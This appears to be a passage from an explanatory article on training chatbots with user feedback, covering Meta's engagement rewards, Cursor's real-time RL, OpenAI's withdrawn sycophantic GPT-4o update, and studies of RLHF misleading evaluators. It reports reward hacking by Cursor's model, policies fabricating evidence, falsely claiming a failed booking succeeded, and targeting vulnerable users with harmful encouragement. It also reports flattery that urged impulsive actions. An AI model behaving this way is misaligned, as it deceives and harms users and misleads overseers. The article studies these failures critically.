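The gain held with users in the sense that they gave more hearts. The 28% increase is about 280 extra hearts per million messages. The confidence intervals are 0.7% to 18.7% for the smaller gain and 18.7% to 37.4% for the larger one. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user may send many.

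With the higher weight, the policy sometimes said goodbye at every turn, even when the user had typed gibberish. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. But the goodbyes explain little of the gain, because adding "bye" to another 2.1% of messages, each with twice the usual chance of a heart, would raise total hearts by only about 2%. More of the increase probably came from a more cheerful tone, which Han and colleagues call the most visible change. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

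Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were correlated with *retention*, the share of users who come back. People whose first-day share of hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in their second week. This correlation doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people return, since someone who already likes the chatbot will probably do both. The paper doesn't report retention for the three trained versions.

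### Other ways to learn from users

Feedback can be closer to what users want when they are trying to finish a task. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the software company Cursor turns programmers' responses to its coding model into rewards and can release an updated model every five hours. In an A/B test, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The model also responded 10.3% faster, which may have improved users' mood.

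The model still learned to exploit the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor's reward thus encouraged too many clarifying questions, unlike the reactions at Meta, which discouraged them.

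Users' messages can give a developer much more information than their clicks. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used logs of public conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of the messages, users tried again and gave some feedback. A Llama model used this feedback to rewrite the unsatisfactory answers, and the researchers trained it to prefer the rewrites. Their human study supported gains in personalization and following instructions. However, the training was not live, and the researchers had replaced ChatGPT's answers with Llama's, so some complaints may not fit the answers they were paired with.

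LLM judges can miss improvements of this kind. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had two models revise answers from real conversations, with and without the user's feedback. Feedback raised the larger model's rate of fixing the problem from 70% to 89%, and the smaller model's from 26% to 53%. In cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred that revision just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

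An LLM also judged which problems had been fixed, but it agreed only weakly with a human check on the real conversations (a kappa of 0.24). Agreement was much higher, at 0.81, on answers where the researchers had inserted errors. On those answers, the judge chose the corrected version 55% of the time for the larger model and 81% for the smaller one. A developer relying on such a judge could reject a change that users had asked for.

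### Whether engagement measures preference

Engagement is a useful measure because it comes from people using the product in conversations they chose to have, and a randomized test shows that the new model caused the change. But people may send more messages because they enjoy a character, because it misunderstood them, or because they find it hard to stop. Meta's annotators also chose the more *engaging* answer, so neither measure shows which answer people thought was better overall.

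The length of a test can also affect the result. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to versions of a Llama model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first, they rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the lead had shrunk to four points. It averaged about ten points over the first week, so a seven-day test would have ended before most of the novelty wore off.

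Signs of attachment grew even as the appeal faded. Participants became sadder each week about conversations ending, especially with the warmer versions. About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. After four weeks, people who had used the warmer versions were 5.8 points more interested in AI companionship, but their emotional and social health was no better. A company that measured only use could count this as a success. But participants chatted on a fixed schedule, so the study shows what they said they wanted, not how much they would have chatted by choice.

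Short tests can also undervalue a better model. MiniMax's *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live*, an account of the role-play apps Talkie and Xingye, describes long-term users who rejected new models, even better ones, because a familiar character suddenly sounded different. Some switched back to the old version. MiniMax later built a way to run tests only on characters that users hadn't met.

MiniMax also found that session length predicted satisfaction well, while the number of turns was a weaker and noisier signal. If Meta's depth measure counts messages, as it seems to, a 19% gain may be weaker evidence of satisfaction than the same gain in time spent. Meta could test this by keeping a small group of users on an old version for several months and asking both groups whether they are glad of the time they spent.

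## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025

Meta used A/B tests to find out when a higher reward-model score had brought no gain with users. OpenAI also ran A/B tests before it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, in April 2025, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after releasing it. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

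### What changed in training

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included newer training data and changes to the model's memory of users. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

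A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, and the signal from users' ratings scores the flattering answer two points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the ratings have 20%, the candid answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. Three changes then each shift another 5% of the total weight from the main signal to the ratings. Any one of them alone leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.25 points, so each change passes when tested alone. Together, they put the flattering answer ahead by 0.05 points.

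Before the release, the combined model generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, measuring their ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how they used the model. The thumbs-up data were weak evidence of quality because the model had been trained to get more thumbs-ups.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly reported. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. OpenAI weighed good test results against a few testers' impressions and released the model because users had responded well. It later called that decision "the wrong call".

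OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI is less sure what caused the shift towards sycophancy than it is about what it added, what its tests showed and what they left out. It called its explanation an early assessment and said the ratings had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. In its accounts, OpenAI doesn't mention training the same model without the ratings, which would have isolated their effect, and it gives no figures for the A/B test. The case is therefore strong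 evidence that a bad model can do well in a user trial, but weaker evidence that thumbs-up data caused the problem.

### Approval now, after checking and later

OpenAI said in an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This suggests dividing human preference into immediate approval, judgment after checking the response, and satisfaction over time.

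A user's rating of the same answer can change over time. Suppose someone writes an angry resignation letter and asks a chatbot for its opinion. The chatbot calls the letter brave, and the user presses thumbs up. The next morning, the user checks their contract, sees that the letter gives the wrong notice period, and no longer thinks the answer was good. Three months later, they may be glad they resigned or wish the chatbot had asked them to wait.

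Thumbs-up data and most public votes record immediate approval, which style can influence. Raters who look up facts or run code judge a response after checking it. Satisfaction over time is the hardest to measure because a developer has to ask the same people again later. Engagement tests like Meta's cover a longer period but record only behavior.

The trial of the GPT-4o update apparently showed a gain in immediate approval. The expert testers' doubts and OpenAI's decision to withdraw the update were closer to considered judgments. But OpenAI didn't report whether trial users who liked the update later changed their minds, so its explanation about satisfaction over time is plausible but untested.

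### Wrong answers that people accepted

Before the GPT-4o update, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared quick judgments with careful ones in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained policies to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. For each task, people judged the answers that policies gave to 250 questions before and after training.

Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, and the policy chose between two options and argued for its choice. Earlier readers with no time limit had established the right answers. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests they wrote.

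The researchers trained two policies on the passages, one using a reward model trained to imitate people's verdicts on arguments and the other using a reward model trained on Arena votes. They rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
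|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers after the policies were trained, but the answers were hardly more accurate. With the first reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. They were no less careful than before, using the full three minutes on passages both before and after training and spending slightly longer on the trained policy's programs.

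The trained policies invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests, which faulty programs often passed. When the researchers rewarded policies for correct answers instead, accuracy improved and the policies misled people much less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), they report that passages were cut so short during training that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to find the answer. The reward models weren't given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it.

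The three researchers repeated the training with Arena votes, using a newer Llama model, the full passages and written reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or the training with the other reward model. They also found cut-off prompts in the programming task but doubted that these explained most of the effect there.

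Another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that cutting long inputs is common in practice, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check long documents. This fairly describes some labeling work, but the original paper presented its setup as standard training and didn't mention these limits.

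The human results still show that people can approve of more answers while getting worse at spotting the wrong ones, but not that this usually happens when the reward model and the policy have the information they need. The policies were also 7-billion-parameter models, now far out of date, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current chatbots.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied users' ratings more directly. They used KTO, which learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels rather than preference pairs. Language models played the users and supplied the ratings. Carroll, who also co-wrote the critique of Wen and colleagues, accepts there that training on user feedback can reward a model for misleading people.

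In one setting, the policy tried to book a ticket for the user, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a poor rating if the policy admitted it, so the policy learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Users would be pleased at first and only later discover that they had no ticket.

In another, therapy-like setting, the researchers varied how many users would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the policy learned to recognize them and behaved harmfully with them, while giving the rest appropriate advice. This earned more reward than treating everyone the same.

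Such a change would barely affect an average. If approval among the vulnerable 2% rose from 50% to 100% and nobody else's changed, overall approval would rise by one percentage point, which would look like a small improvement in an A/B test. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem either, since the policy scored about the same on them as before training.

The researchers tried using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the policy stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead. Adding ordinary safety data to training improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce harmful behavior in the therapy setting.

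These results also come from small models from 2024 and simulated users. The researchers designed those users to reward bad behavior, so the experiment can't show how common such users are. It does show that a small group's feedback can change how a policy treats that group without much effect on how it treats anyone else.

### Flattery in newer models

People tend to prefer flattering advice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When the Reddit community had judged a poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The models included GPT-5 and a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so sycophancy didn't begin with the April update.

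In one of three experiments in a 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, which was instructed to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. Participants who got the agreeable version felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship than those who got the other version. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

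A developer who compared the two versions by users' ratings would have picked the agreeable one. But the experiment probably overstates how much people like flattery, because the other chatbot had instructions to call their behavior unreasonable and morally unacceptable. A balanced chatbot might have done better. The study also measured people's intentions immediately after the chat, not whether they later apologized or regretted the advice.

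Ratings from real use show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for any that might distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgment or lead them to act against their own values. In a separate sample of ordinary use, severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

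Users gave these potentially harmful conversations a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when users seemed to have already acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and regretting it. But ratings stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and most of those users showed no regret.

Thumbs-up data can therefore reveal only harms that users have noticed. This comparison is partly circular, because the researchers relied in part on expressions of regret to identify the conversations in which users had acted. The ratings also don't show whether the same users would have preferred a more careful answer.

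### What approval data are good for

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that developers want this feedback because it costs nothing to collect, arrives continuously and can help a model adapt to different users. It also comes from the product's own users instead of paid raters. OpenAI still considers thumbs-up and thumbs-down data useful, since a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. OpenAI was also monitoring user feedback, among other signals, when it decided to withdraw the update. Jin and colleagues, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues, found that written feedback can help too.

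Not every reward model trained on preferences encourages harmful agreement. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit harmful deference, such as a request for a verdict on someone's partner, and had the reward model choose the best of up to 32 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its choices were harmful about as often as answers picked at random. Reinforcement learning could have a larger effect, because it typically optimizes more strongly than choosing among 32 answers.

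### New release tests

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over issues such as deception or personality, even if A/B tests looked good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some volunteers try certain models early. In its earlier account, OpenAI had promised to revise how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily.

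GPT-5, the next major model, was less sycophantic by OpenAI's measures. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes the results from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of prompts, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

These are large improvements, and the A/B result shows that they weren't limited to prompts OpenAI had chosen. But GPT-5 was a new model, so the figures don't separate the effect of the release tests from changes in training. *GPT-5s Are Alive* also warns that training against obvious flattery may produce flattery that users don't notice. The policy that learned to discourage bookings is a small example of this, though there is no direct evidence that training had this effect on GPT-5.

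In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model again, with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of the company's standards for users in distress, and describes a new test for emotional reliance on the chatbot. Language models grade the answers in these safety tests, so the results are subject to the usual limits of LLM judges.

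Not all users welcomed the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes people's strong bonds with older models and argues that companies should give several months' notice before removing one. Some users may have missed the flattery, but others, like MiniMax's long-term users, may have wanted a familiar chatbot back. OpenAI would need to ask them again after a few months with GPT-5 to learn which model they preferred in the long run.
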